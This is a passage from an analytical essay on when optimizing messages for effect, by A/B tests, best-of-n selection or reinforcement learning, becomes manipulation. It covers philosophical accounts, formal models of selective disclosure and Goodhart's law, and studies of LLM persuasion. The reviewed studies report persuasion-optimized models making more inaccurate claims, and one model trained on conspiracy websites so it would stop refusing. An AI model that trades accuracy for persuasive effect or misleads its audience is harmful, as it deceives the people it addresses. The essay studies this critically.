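One can reply to the objection by granting that the three texts are equally innocent but denying step 6. On this view, manipulating is something people do with words, so an act can be manipulative even if the text isn't. Iago, for instance, supports his false story about Othello's wife with a handkerchief that turns up in another man's possession. If a servant who knew nothing of the plot had mentioned the handkerchief in the same words, Othello might have reached the same false conclusion, but the servant wouldn't have manipulated him.

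The example shows that a speaker's purpose can affect whether a message is manipulative. But Iago wants Othello to believe something Iago knows to be false, while the clinic wants patients to get a flu shot and gives them true information that helps them do so. Critics of message testing still have to explain why wanting the highest attendance would also make a true and useful sentence manipulative. Klenk's indifference account is one attempt to explain this.

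Another pair of Cohen's cases suggests that purpose alone doesn't determine whether a message is manipulative either. In both, David hopes that a friend of Dina's will come to a party if Dina does, and he truthfully tells Dina that the guests will include people who could help her career. In the first case, Dina has asked him whether she should go, while in the second, David approaches her, knowing that she is attracted to him. Cohen sees manipulation only in the second case, although David's hidden motive and his advice are the same in both. By similar reasoning, a receptionist who reads the clinic's winning text to a patient who called about flu shots isn't manipulating that patient, but sending the text to people who never asked is easier to criticize.

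Someone who denies step 6 also has to say what is wrong with a manipulative act that leaves the patient no worse informed and no less reasonable than the nurse's act would have. Klenk's distinction between acting manipulatively and being manipulated leaves room for such an act. Marcia Baron, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, treats manipulativeness as a vice, a tendency to go too far in how, how much and for what ends one tries to influence others. On this view, the criticism is of the clinic's character and would be just as fair if the clinic had never sent a text. Patients may have good reason to care about the clinic's character, but criticizing it is different from complaining that "you manipulated me".

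### Judging the rule that produces the messages

A second reply is to accept that sending the plain text manipulated nobody but deny step 7. On this view, we should judge the policy, meaning the rule that determines which message goes out in each situation. The nurse's rule is to tell patients what they would want to know. The rule behind an unrestricted test is to send whatever brings in the most people. Both rules lead to the Mill Road text this week, but they would lead to different messages in a week when a false claim that doses are running out would bring in more people.

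This reply is particularly strong for chatbots, which produce far more messages than anyone can check. El-Sayed and colleagues note that a chatbot can adjust its approach after each answer a user gives, and that long conversations allow it to persuade in steps too small to notice. Judging one message at a time can miss this, as Cohen's example of the "salami technique" shows. Daphne wants Gabby to choose D over A. Gabby has no preference between the two, so Daphne gives her good reasons first to choose B, then to move to C, and finally to move to D. Each argument is fair and Gabby never acts unreasonably, but Cohen thinks Daphne manipulated her. If so, the fault lies in the plan that connects the arguments.

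One can also apply a message-based standard to a whole policy. Tarsney suggests testing an AI system by comparing what people believe or choose before reading its output, what they believe or choose afterward, and what they endorse when given the relevant information and time to think. Repeated across many people and questions, this comparison would measure how bad a policy is without considering how developers designed it. But testing a single model would take thousands of hours of work, and developers can easily make new variants, so Tarsney doubts that anyone could do it at scale and proposes training other AI systems to detect misleading output.

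A bad policy doesn't make everything it produces bad. A mechanic who says whatever sells the most repairs will sometimes tell a customer, correctly, that her brakes are worn. She would be right to find another mechanic and to trust his next diagnosis less. But what he told her was true, and most people would hesitate to say that he manipulated her on that occasion. Patients who got the plain flu text are in much the same position.

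Policies are also hard to pin down. The clinic might describe its rule as "send the winner", "send the winner unless it is false" or "send the winner unless a manager objects", and all three might have led to the same texts so far. If the clinic only ever ran one test, these rules differ only in what it would have done in other cases. The identical-message objection then applies to policies too, because two clinics that have sent identical texts may still have different policies. Someone who judges policies has to accept that these clinics can be judged differently, or else judge a clinic only by what it has sent.

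### Messages that exist because of how they influence people

The third reply rejects step 2 but keeps a condition about the influence itself. Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson developed this mixed account in *Manipulative Machines*, and Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) gives a short version. They begin with an engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to suggest videos that will interest people, measured by how long they watch and how often they click on ads. After some training, the algorithm shows people in the US extremist videos that call for insurrection, together with ads for guns, because this combination holds the attention both of those who like the videos and of those who find them repulsive. The engineer didn't intend this, but something still seems to have manipulated these viewers, so Pepp and colleagues look for an account that doesn't require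 intentions.

Manipulation can't be defined as any influence that bypasses a person's rational decision-making. In one counterexample, Daniel has been sober for three months after leaving a relationship built on heavy drinking. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, and he suddenly wants to get drunk. The sight of the stranger's face bypasses his reasoning, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him.

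A patch of mud on the pavement can illustrate the same point. Suppose it makes people cross the street and walk past a bakery, where the smell tempts some of them to break their diets. Nobody would call the mud manipulative. If the baker notices and starts watering it every morning, the case seems different. The mud has the same effect on people as before, but it is now there partly because of that effect.

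Pepp and colleagues therefore require that a behavior or feature tend to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and that this tendency be part of why the behavior or feature is there. The Instagram algorithm meets both conditions, but the stranger's face fails the second, since its effect on Daniel doesn't explain why it looks the way it does.

Optimization can easily produce messages that meet the second condition. A clinic sends the winner of its test because that message tends to raise attendance, and reinforcement learning favors sentences because of the rewards they earned. Nobody has to intend the result or even notice it. But a message meets the condition only if it was selected because it tends to get around people's reasoning, not merely because it works. If the Mill Road text won because patients learned that they could come after work, it was selected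 because it was useful to people who were thinking about when to go. It isn't manipulative, even if nobody vetted the other 19 variants. If the shaming text won because it made people feel guilty, both conditions hold.

A test can help tell these cases apart. If the clinic compares the opening hours alone with the opening hours plus "Don't let your family down", and keeps the longer version because it does better, then the added line is there because of its effect on patients. The clinic still has to judge whether the line bypasses reasoning or reminds some people of a good reason to come, such as a grandmother with a weak heart. And if a shaming text does better only by chance, the clinic isn't using it because of any power to shame people into coming.

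The table applies three accounts to four cases, and it extends the definition of El-Sayed and colleagues to texts written by people.

| Case | El-Sayed and colleagues | Mixed account | Indifference account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text by the nurse | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Not manipulative |
| Plain text that won a test open to any variant | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Manipulative |
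| Shaming text that won such a test because it shamed people | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| Shaming text that went out by accident | Manipulative | Not manipulative | Not manipulative |

### What each side has to give up

Pepp and colleagues can agree with the objection about the plain text, but they have to reject it for the shaming text. A patient who received that text by accident feels the same shame as one whose clinic selected it, and might be puzzled to hear that only the other patient was manipulated. Pepp and colleagues can reply that the first patient has a complaint about carelessness, and that a system that produces a hurtful sentence once by chance differs from one that keeps producing such sentences because they work. That difference matters for preventing future messages, but it doesn't help her with the one she received.

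Defenders of a purely message-based account have the opposite problem. They can give both patients the same answer, but they have trouble with the case of Daniel and the mud, where something bypasses a person's reasoning and nobody thinks it manipulates him. They could restrict their account to messages, which would exclude mud and faces, but then they need to explain why messages are special. A natural answer is that people produce messages to influence others, and that answer already depends on where messages come from.

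Anyone who thinks that selecting messages for effect is manipulative in itself has to accept that it need not impair the audience's reasoning. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, distinguishes the kind of persuasion a speaker engages in from whether the resulting change of mind is rational. He takes up a definition by Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas, on which persuasion is rational when one person gets another to adopt an attitude only by giving reasons, the other adopts it because she recognizes those reasons, and the persuader intends all of this. If a clinic sends whichever text message performs best in testing, nobody there need intend that patients respond to reasons, so the clinic may not be engaged in rational persuasion. But a patient who comes because she learned that the clinic is open after work has responded to a reason, just as she would have if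 a nurse had written to her.

McKenna makes the same point with an almost unnarrated video of the horrors of factory farming. On some definitions it isn't rational persuasion, because nobody states any reasons, but viewers who change their minds may be as rational as people who read an argument. This helps defend the plain flu text, and perhaps also a photograph of a crowded flu ward that won a test.

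It doesn't follow that senders may use any method that leads to rational changes of mind, and McKenna argues at length against that conclusion. One of his examples is a historian who claims to be setting out the plain facts about a figure he admires but selects the flattering ones. McKenna thinks the historian is clearly manipulative, even though he may be engaged in rational persuasion. A defender of message-based accounts can agree, as long as "what a message says" includes what it leaves out. Noggle's ideals, which require people to attend to everything relevant, allow for this, as does Tarsney's comparison with a fully informed reader. But nobody can spot an omission by reading the message alone. The variants the clinic discarded are a good place to start when checking whether the winning flu text leaves out something patients should know, such as the sore arm.

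## Formal models of what selection for effect does to a message

How much a reader should believe a clinic's message also depends on the variants the clinic discarded. People usually take a good argument as a sign that its conclusion is true, but it is a weaker sign if the sender would have found a good argument whether or not the conclusion was true. Selection can also change a message's content by favoring texts that give reasons or texts that exploit a cognitive bias. Two small models separate these effects, using illustrative numbers rather than measured ones.

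### How many tries the sender had

Suppose a clinic wants patients to believe that this year's flu vaccine works better than last year's, and asks a language model for a short argument. If the claim is true, the draft has a 0.8 chance of convincing a careful layperson. If it is false, the draft still has a 0.2 chance of doing so, by relying on a study that favored this year's vaccine by chance. The clinic asks once and sends the draft only if it is convincing. A patient who receives it can then work out the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing this evidence if the claim is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Here the ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4, so a patient who thought the claim was as likely as not should now give it odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 percent.

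Now let the clinic ask for up to $k$ drafts and send one that succeeded, without mentioning the failures. It has something to send unless every draft failed, so the ratio becomes

$$\frac{1-0.2^k}{1-0.8^k}$$

With five tries, the chance of at least one success is 0.9997 if the claim is true and 0.672 if it is false. The ratio is about 1.49, which takes a patient from even odds to about 60 percent. With 20 tries, the chances are almost 1 and 0.988, the ratio is about 1.01, and the patient should end up at 50.3 percent. The text may be identical to one from a clinic that tried only once, which would justify 80 percent.

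Patients who don't know about the extra tries will be too confident in the clinic's claims. If a clinic searched like this for 1,000 claims, half of them true, with 20 tries each, it would find a convincing argument for all 500 true claims and about 494 of the false ones. Patients who thought each argument came from a single try would be 80 percent confident in each of the 994 claims, but only about half of those claims would be true.

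This complicates the identical-message objection without refuting it. Two patients who read the same words will be equally convinced, as the objection assumes, but the evidence justifies that confidence for only one of them. Tarsney's standard can capture this difference if the number of tries is public, because his semi-ideal reader has seen all publicly available information. If the clinic keeps the number private, neither the text nor the public record reveals the problem.

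The model doesn't apply to every A/B test. If a draft fails because the writer could find no good study, that is evidence about the vaccine, but a greeting that draws fewer patients is not. The model also assumes that drafts succeed or fail independently. Twenty drafts from one language model may repeat each other, in which case they count as fewer than 20.

### Filtered evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality, makes a similar argument without a formula in his essay *A Rational Argument*. A campaign manager wants to build an impeccable rational case for Mortimer Q. Snodgrass, a mayoral candidate, using only true and relevant facts. Yudkowsky replies that this is impossible, because the manager fixed the conclusion before looking for the argument. A newspaper has sent the candidates 16 questions, and Snodgrass compares well with his rivals on all but one, which asks whether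 he has ever been a supervillain. If the manager publishes the questionnaire without that item, voters have to consider why they are seeing these 15 answers, as well as the answers themselves, and infer that others exist. Yudkowsky thinks the manager went wrong even earlier, when he checked whether the questionnaire favored Snodgrass before deciding to publish it.

How much a listener should infer from a report depends on the speaker's rule for choosing what to report. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky imagines a coin that is equally likely to be one that lands heads two thirds of the time or one that lands heads one third of the time. A speaker flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the speaker decided in advance to report those three flips, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favors heads. If the speaker's rule was to report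 every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favors tails.

Yudkowsky's verdict on the campaign manager is too strong for some searches. *The Bottom Line* describes two boxes, one of which contains a diamond, and a clever arguer who works for whichever box's owner bids more. He lists whatever signs favor his client's box, so his conclusion is evidence only of who paid more. After 20 tries, the argument in the flu example is nearly as uninformative, but after five it still has a likelihood ratio of 1.49, because the clinic would fail to find an argument for a false claim about a third of the time. A hired arguer's success is stronger evidence when false claims are harder to argue for convincingly.

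Careful readers can make it harder to find a convincing draft for a false claim. Suppose patients check sources well enough that a draft for a false claim convinces them only one time in 100. Twenty tries then give a likelihood ratio of about 5.5 instead of 1.01, enough to move them from even odds to 85 percent. If they can check the argument completely, no draft for a false claim succeeds, and the number of tries stops mattering. A mathematician who discards a thousand faulty proofs and publishes the one that works has still proved the theorem. Likewise, Yudkowsky points out that a buyer who can examine the box himself can add up all the signs without the arguer's help.

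Confirming that each statement in a message is true is not a complete check. Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014), in *Strategic Private Experimentation*, give the example of a car manufacturers' lobby that argues stricter emission standards aren't feasible because drivers are getting heavier. A regulator can verify the trend, but the driver is only a small part of the weight a car has to move. By contrast, a patient can check the plain flu text's whole claim, that the shots are free at Mill Road until 8 pm, by phoning or turning up, so testing 20 variants doesn't make the opening hours less credible.

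### Senders who hide their failures

Economists study this problem as selective disclosure, in which a sender shows favorable results and conceals the rest. Felgenhauer and Schulte work out how long a sender will keep searching if he looks for arguments in private, pays a cost for each try, and earns a fixed gain if he persuades a decision maker who understands his incentives. With the chances of 0.8 and 0.2 used above, their formulas imply that if the gain is between 2 and about 3.1 times the cost of a try, the sender stops after one failure, because the failure makes him doubt the claim too. A single argument from him then keeps its full ratio of 4. If the gain is five times the cost or more, he never gives up, even when he is almost sure that the claim is false, so a single argument from him is no evidence for it.

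The decision maker can respond by asking for more arguments. Good arguments are rarer for a false claim than for a true one, so a high standard makes the search costlier for an agent defending a false claim, and he is more likely to give up. The standard should rise with how much the agent gains from persuading. An agent for whom persuasion is worth 50 times the cost of a try would have to show more than ten arguments before they counted for anything. Felgenhauer and Schulte conclude that the same evidence can be more persuasive from a small group of environmentalists than from a big firm.

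This remedy fails when tries cost nothing. The agent would then eventually meet any standard, whether or not the claim is true, so no number of arguments can persuade a decision maker who knows this. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) identifies the computing resources that a person or machine needs to generate persuasive messages as a key driver of the cost of persuasion. A language model that drafts at low cost brings senders closer to the case in which arguments are no evidence for a claim. Felgenhauer and Schulte also show that persuasion becomes impossible for agents with high stakes if they can present only a limited number of arguments, and a text message has room for one or two. A known limit on the number of tries would help. If patients knew that the clinic could produce no more than 20 drafts, and it sent them ten independent arguments that all convinced them, the ratio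 would be about 385.

Patients rarely know the limit on tries, and that hurts honest senders too. Suppose half of all clinics try once, half try 20 times, and patients can't tell them apart. A convincing argument then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, so patients should be only 60 percent confident in a claim from a clinic that tried once. If they knew it had tried once, they should be 80 percent confident.

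Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, analyze a sender who runs one public test and can then run others in private, disclosing only the results it likes. If the receiver knows that the sender can run at most three more, the sender can run three uninformative ones and publish them all, which proves that it has hidden nothing. If the receiver is sufficiently unsure of the maximum, and the sender could gain by hiding results, the sender always does worse than if it could commit to stopping after the public test. One of their examples is drug companies, which must register some trials in advance but sometimes hold back unfavorable results from trials they run after approval. On this analysis, a clinic that searched honestly would benefit from a public record of every draft.

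A sender with many facts can show more than the best one. In the model in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022), a nearly optimal strategy is to exaggerate somewhat, then select enough facts to resemble what a reader would expect if the exaggerated claim were true. Readers who can't tell how many facts the sender had will find the evidence ambiguous, though less so if single facts distinguish clearly between the possibilities.

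But more searching doesn't always make evidence weaker. In the flu example, an argument either convinces or fails, but readers can sometimes see how strong an argument is. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares how informative a random draw and the highest of several draws are to an evaluator who knows how the draw was selected. If the noise in the draws is normal, the highest draw is more informative. The highest of ten normal draws is too high by 1.54 standard deviations on average, but the evaluator can subtract that excess, and the highest draw varies only about 60 percent as much as a single draw. With exponential noise, which produces very high values more often, the highest draw is less informative than a random one.

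This benefit depends on evaluators making the correction. *Persuasion Bias in Science* tested an earlier version of the model in a laboratory, where some participants acted as researchers who chose samples and others as evaluators who judged them. The researchers behaved as the theory predicted, but the evaluators departed from it significantly. The researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the sample.

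Competition between senders can sometimes make up for what readers miss. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that a sophisticated decision maker who knows what the parties want may get all the relevant information from them even if they don't compete. If the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition isn't generally enough, though it helps if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. The prosecution and defense in a trial have opposed interests, but no one texts patients about the weaknesses in the clinic's argument.

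### When every claim has a good argument

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (2026) considers a world in which good-looking arguments are available for almost anything. It predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes, and argues that technical problems in training make it plausible that such systems won't be reliably truthful. The main harm it identifies is undercutting defeat, which means learning something that removes your evidence's support for a belief without giving you any reason to think the belief false. For example, when the patient learns that the clinic had 20 tries, her confidence should drop from 80 percent to 50.3 percent, but no further. If she can't tell which arguments came out of such a search, she has to discount them all, including sound arguments from people who searched honestly.

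The paper also warns that highly persuasive AI could encourage motivated reasoning. For example, someone who dislikes needles could ask a chatbot for reasons to skip the flu shot and get a convincing list.

Yudkowsky warns that readers can take this discounting too far, using "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to ignore any evidence they dislike. He notes that even if the world's cleverest arguer points out that the sun is shining, it is probably still daytime. People who already know the best arguments on their own side have no reason to think an opponent's argument hides new ones. Filtering is most dangerous for someone who is hearing about an issue for the first time and hears only one side.

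The pessimistic conclusion also depends on super-persuasive systems succeeding about equally often with true and false claims. If better systems mostly find real evidence that people had overlooked, they will succeed more often with true claims, and their arguments will be better evidence for what they claim. The paper's second premise, about truthfulness, therefore matters as much as its forecast of persuasive ability.

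### Reasons, exploitation and luck

Selection also determines which text patients read. Treat the measured effect of each candidate message as the sum of three parts:

$$E = r + m + \varepsilon$$

Here $r$ is the part of the effect that comes from giving people reasons, $m$ is the part that comes from exploiting a cognitive bias or an undeserved feeling, and $\varepsilon$ is noise, such as which patients happened to get which text. All three are in percentage points of attendance, compared with the average candidate. The clinic sees only the total and sends the message with the highest score. If $r$, $m$ and the noise are jointly normal, the expected gain in exploitation from choosing the best of $n$ candidates is

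$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}(m, E)}{\operatorname{sd}(E)} \times e_n$$

The covariance is positive if candidates with more exploitation tend to score higher. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the scores gives the average rise in $m$ per standard deviation of score. The last factor, $e_n$, is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, or how many standard deviations above average the winner is expected to score. It is 1.54 for 10 candidates, 2.51 for 100 and 3.85 for 10,000. With $r$ in place of $m$, the same formula gives the gain in reasons.

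The table shows what happens when the clinic takes the best of 100 candidates and the noise has a standard deviation of 2.

| Candidates | Sd of $r$ | Sd of $m$ | Correlation | Gain in $r$ | Gain in $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons vary more | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| Exploitation varies more | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| Exploitation displaces reasons | 1 | 2 | −0.8 | −0.6 | 2.5 |

For example, when reasons vary more, the variances of the three parts are 4, 1 and 4. These sum to 9, so the scores have a standard deviation of 3. The covariance of $r$ with the score is 4, and $(4/3) \times 2.51 \approx 3.3$.

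Swapping the spreads of reasons and exploitation swaps their gains, but the clinic couldn't detect the swap from its results. Either way, the winning message scores about 7.5 points above average in the test and keeps about 4.2 of them when it goes out to everybody, because the rest was luck. Patients come in equally often, but if reasons vary more, they come mostly because the clinic told them something useful, and if exploitation varies more, mostly because it pressured or misled them.

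When exploitation takes the place of reasons in a message, the winning draft is less informative than the average draft. This could happen with short texts, where "Shame on you" takes up the space needed for the opening hours, even if the staff were willing to send an informative text.

Under these assumptions, exploitation gains more than reasons exactly when it varies more among the candidates, whatever the correlation between the two. Reasons decline only if, in addition, the correlation is sufficiently negative, which with these spreads means below −0.5. Having more candidates makes the gains and losses larger without changing their direction. With 10,000 candidates instead of 100, each figure in the table grows by about half.

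Optimization therefore favors exploiting biases only if the candidates meet these conditions, which can differ between clinics. Vetting the pool changes the conditions by reducing the spread of $m$ before the test begins. The writer's instructions also matter. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* suggests that the measured benefit of its reward model is probably a lower bound, because the model chose only among replies written under the same prompt. The methods that made models more persuasive in that study also made them less accurate, as one would expect if persuasive and accurate content compete.

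*Persuasion through selective disclosure* (2020) models firms and campaigns that collect personal data and use it to decide what to tell each person, and shows that this selection can benefit receivers as well as senders. A clinic that mentions its wheelchair ramp only to patients who use wheelchairs is selecting for effect, but the message works because the ramp gives those patients a reason to choose the clinic.

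### Goodhart's law

A common statement of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. If the clinic wants informed patients but measures attendance, exploitation and noise account for the difference between the two. Formal work on the law studies how much damage results as selection becomes stricter.

For normal distributions, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proves that if the goal varies more than the gap, pushing the measure up also pushes the goal up, even if the goal and the gap are negatively correlated. The goal can also rise when this condition isn't met. In the table's first case, the goal has a variance of 4 and the gap a variance of 5, yet reasons still gain because the goal and the gap are independent. The paper calls this outcome benign because the goal keeps rising, although its correlation with the measure shrinks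 toward zero. Among the very best-scoring flu texts, a slightly higher score would then be almost no evidence that a text is more informative.

Optimization can do much more harm when extreme values are more common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if the gap between the measure and the goal follows a power law, in which huge values are rare but not negligible, the measure can become negatively correlated with the goal. It would then be better to stop optimizing early. According to the paper, even if the measure has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal, a sender shouldn't select fewer than the top 14 percent of candidates. Safely selecting the top 1 percent, which is equivalent to taking the best of 100 messages, requires a correlation of 0.99995.

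Generating more drafts changes what kind of message wins when a lie is rare but effective. Suppose one draft in 1,000 falsely claims that doses are running out, and that this claim raises attendance by 20 points. A clinic that writes ten drafts has about a 1 percent chance of having such a draft in its pool. With 100 drafts the chance is about 10 percent. With 10,000 it is a near certainty, and the lie will almost always win.

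### When training changes the pool

Best-of-n search leaves the writer as it was, so the next batch of drafts is like the last. Reinforcement learning shifts the whole pool, and how far depends on $\tau$, the strength of the penalty in the formula of Liu and colleagues. Let the reward be the score $E$ and the noise be the reward model's own errors. For a normal pool, training then raises the average exploitation in everything the model writes by

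$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}(m, E)}{\tau}$$

The covariance is the same as before, so training moves the average text in the same direction as best-of-n search moves the winner. The candidates still determine whether that direction is toward reasons or exploitation, but the size of the shift now depends on $\tau$ instead of the number of drafts. In the case where exploitation displaces reasons, a $\tau$ of 1 makes the average text lose 0.6 points of reasons and gain 2.4 of exploitation, about the same changes as in the winner of 100 drafts. With $\tau$ at 0.5, both figures double. The clinic would need hundreds of thousands of drafts to get 4.8 points of exploitation from best-of-n search.

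Training can thus turn kinds of text that the starting model hardly ever wrote into its ordinary output, and another round of training starts from there. Staff who vetted the original pool would have to vet the new one too. The calculation also becomes less reliable as training goes on, because it relies on the spreads and correlations in the original pool and on a reward model that learned from texts like those. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains systems on an imperfect reward with increasing pressure, in simple simulated worlds such as grids, and measures how far their performance by the true reward falls from its peak.

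A system that runs for long enough can change its audience as well as its messages. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* mentions recommendation systems on social networks, which can create addictive behavior in the people whose clicks they measure. Patients who have received shaming reminders for three winters may stop responding to a plain one, and the plain reminder would then do worse in the clinic's next test.

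## Experiments that train or prompt language models to persuade

The formal models leave open whether selecting messages for effect favors those that give reasons or those that exploit the audience. Testing this in language models requires optimizing one for persuasion, trying its messages on an audience and examining what it writes. Several teams have done parts of this, some with people as the audience and some with software. Some only told a model to be persuasive, without selecting anything for effect.

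### Choosing the reply with the highest predicted effect

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. Its three experiments included 76,977 UK adults, most of whom discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. These participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The model had instructions to persuade them of one of 707 positions, balanced between left and right. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation. It averaged about 9 points after conversations averaging nine minutes. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

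In the second experiment, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the person saw only the one that the reward model scored highest. The third experiment used 20 drafts per turn. Over an average conversation of seven turns, a participant read seven replies out of 80 or more. This is best-of-n search, with change of opinion as the persuasion metric and real people as the audience.

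The reward model worked well on Llama, a family of models that Meta lets anyone download, adding 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3. The small version, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. For commercial models, the average gain was only 0.6 points on top of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which gives the reward model less to choose from. This fits the formula for best-of-n search, in which the gain is smaller when the candidates vary less.

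The researchers also tried the simpler method of training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.3 points, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, found nearly the opposite pattern. In it, 835 Americans read texts on ten divisive questions, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. Some read a neutral text, some read texts by GPT-4, and the others read texts by a small Llama model at one of three stages of training. The model first learned from conspiracy websites, because it would otherwise refuse to make a text more persuasive. It then learned from claims paired with arguments for them, and finally from pairs of arguments for the same claim, where one argument had shifted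 readers' ratings clearly more than the other.

Only the third stage selected for persuasive effect, and it added almost nothing, since its results differed from the second stage's by 0.03 standard deviations. The second stage had improved on the first by 0.30 standard deviations, which put its average reader ahead of roughly 62 percent of those who read the conspiracy-trained model.

That improvement is hard to interpret, because a model that has just learned to write like a conspiracy website may have a lot of room to argue better. The experiment can't show how the persuasion data would have affected an ordinary model. The third stage may also have changed the model too little, since its learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model, was at least ten times lower than in the second. GPT-4 did no better than the neutral text, so reading one short text on each question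 may have moved people too little to reveal small differences. The study's three hypotheses all concern how far opinions moved, not whether the texts were true, so the study is evidence about how well optimization works rather than what kind of text it selects.

### Facts as the source of the effect

Hackenburg and colleagues also randomly varied the models' instructions. Some models were told only to be as persuasive as possible, while others were given one of seven further strategies. The most persuasive instruction was to present plenty of high-quality facts and evidence, which produced an effect of 10.6 points against 8.3 for the basic instruction, a gain of 27 percent. Some strategies that psychologists have recommended did worse than the basic instruction, including moral reframing, which fits the case to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views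 before arguing. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points.

This doesn't fit the simple view that a system optimized for persuasion learns to exploit people's weaknesses. The researchers had GPT-4o count the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Instructions that produced more claims were generally more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the facts instruction and fewer than 10 without it. The number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions in the three experiments, and for 75 percent among commercial models. A flu text that worked this way would be closer to one that explains the risk to people with asthma than to one that shames them.

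The number of claims explains much less of the reward model's effect. The reward model raised the Llama models' average by 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points it added, or roughly a seventh. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from comparing instructions rather than drafts, but it leaves about two points unexplained. The reward model might have picked drafts with more relevant facts, a friendlier tone, or something that counts as manipulative on some accounts, and counting claims doesn't show which.

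A large effect of facts doesn't prove that people weighed them. Hackenburg and colleagues randomized the instructions, not the number of claims, and an instruction to cite evidence may also change a model's manner. Also, 25 claims in nine minutes is about one every 20 seconds. Dual-process theories in psychology distinguish people who examine arguments from people who rely on surface cues, and the number of facts could be such a cue. A participant who gives in because the AI seems knowledgeable has hardly responded to reasons, even if every fact was true. The researchers also found that people who felt they had learned more were more persuaded, which is compatible with either explanation. They expect that AI could outdo even elite human persuaders because it produces information so fast. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested this prediction against champion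 debaters.

### The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy

Another version of GPT-4o, with access to web search, rated the accuracy of all 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Of these, 81 percent scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. But the instruction that persuaded best also lowered accuracy in the most persuasive models. The table shows the share of claims that counted as accurate.

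| Model | Told to use facts and evidence | Other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The drop appears in every row, but GPT-4.5, given the same instruction in both experiments, scored 16 points higher in one than in the other, so any single figure is weak evidence.

Comparisons between commercial models are harder to interpret because the researchers couldn't see how OpenAI had trained its models, and so can't say whether the training rewarded persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. In the second experiment, more than 30 percent of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same as for the small Llama model. The rate for GPT-3.5, released more than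 two years earlier, was about 13 points lower.

The Llama models' share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points when the reward model selected their replies for persuasive effect. Training the same models to imitate persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points but did not make them more persuasive.

For the other result, the researchers estimated the effect of a campaign that used every available method at once. They trained a statistical model to predict which combinations of language model, instruction, training and personalization persuade most, and then looked at the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. This is close to what a sender does after a large round of A/B tests. The effect in these conversations was 15.9 points, against 9.4 on average, and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The AI made 22.5 claims per conversation instead of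 5.6, and 30 percent of them were inaccurate instead of 16 percent. Multiplying these figures gives almost seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one, and about 16 accurate claims instead of about five.

The evidence suggests that the false claims did not make the messages more persuasive. In one arm of the second experiment, the researchers told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, while its persuasive effect fell by 0.7 points, a change that could be chance. Across all the conditions, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a byproduct. One possible explanation is that a model told to keep producing facts runs out of accurate ones.

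The fabrication arm is a weak test because the instruction to make things up changed the accuracy of so few claims. If the conclusion is nevertheless correct, a persuasion metric favors neither true nor false claims, and the resulting system is more like Frankfurt's bullshitter, who is indifferent to the truth, than his liar. Vetting may also sacrifice little persuasive effect. A developer who removed drafts with false claims before the reward model scored them would lose persuasive effect only to the extent that the remaining drafts had fewer or worse claims.

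The accuracy ratings have two limits. The automatic fact-checker was validated on 198 messages, where its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with the average ratings of two professionals, but all those messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and not from the models that later made the most errors. Rating claims one by one also misses omissions. A model that gave 25 true facts in favor of a policy and none against it would get a perfect score.

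The participants were also paid volunteers. They could leave after two turns and still collect their fee. Most stayed longer, but the researchers doubt that many people would have a long political discussion with a chatbot outside a survey. The absolute effects may therefore be smaller elsewhere, though this is less of a concern for comparisons between one instruction and another.

### Simulated audiences and invented details

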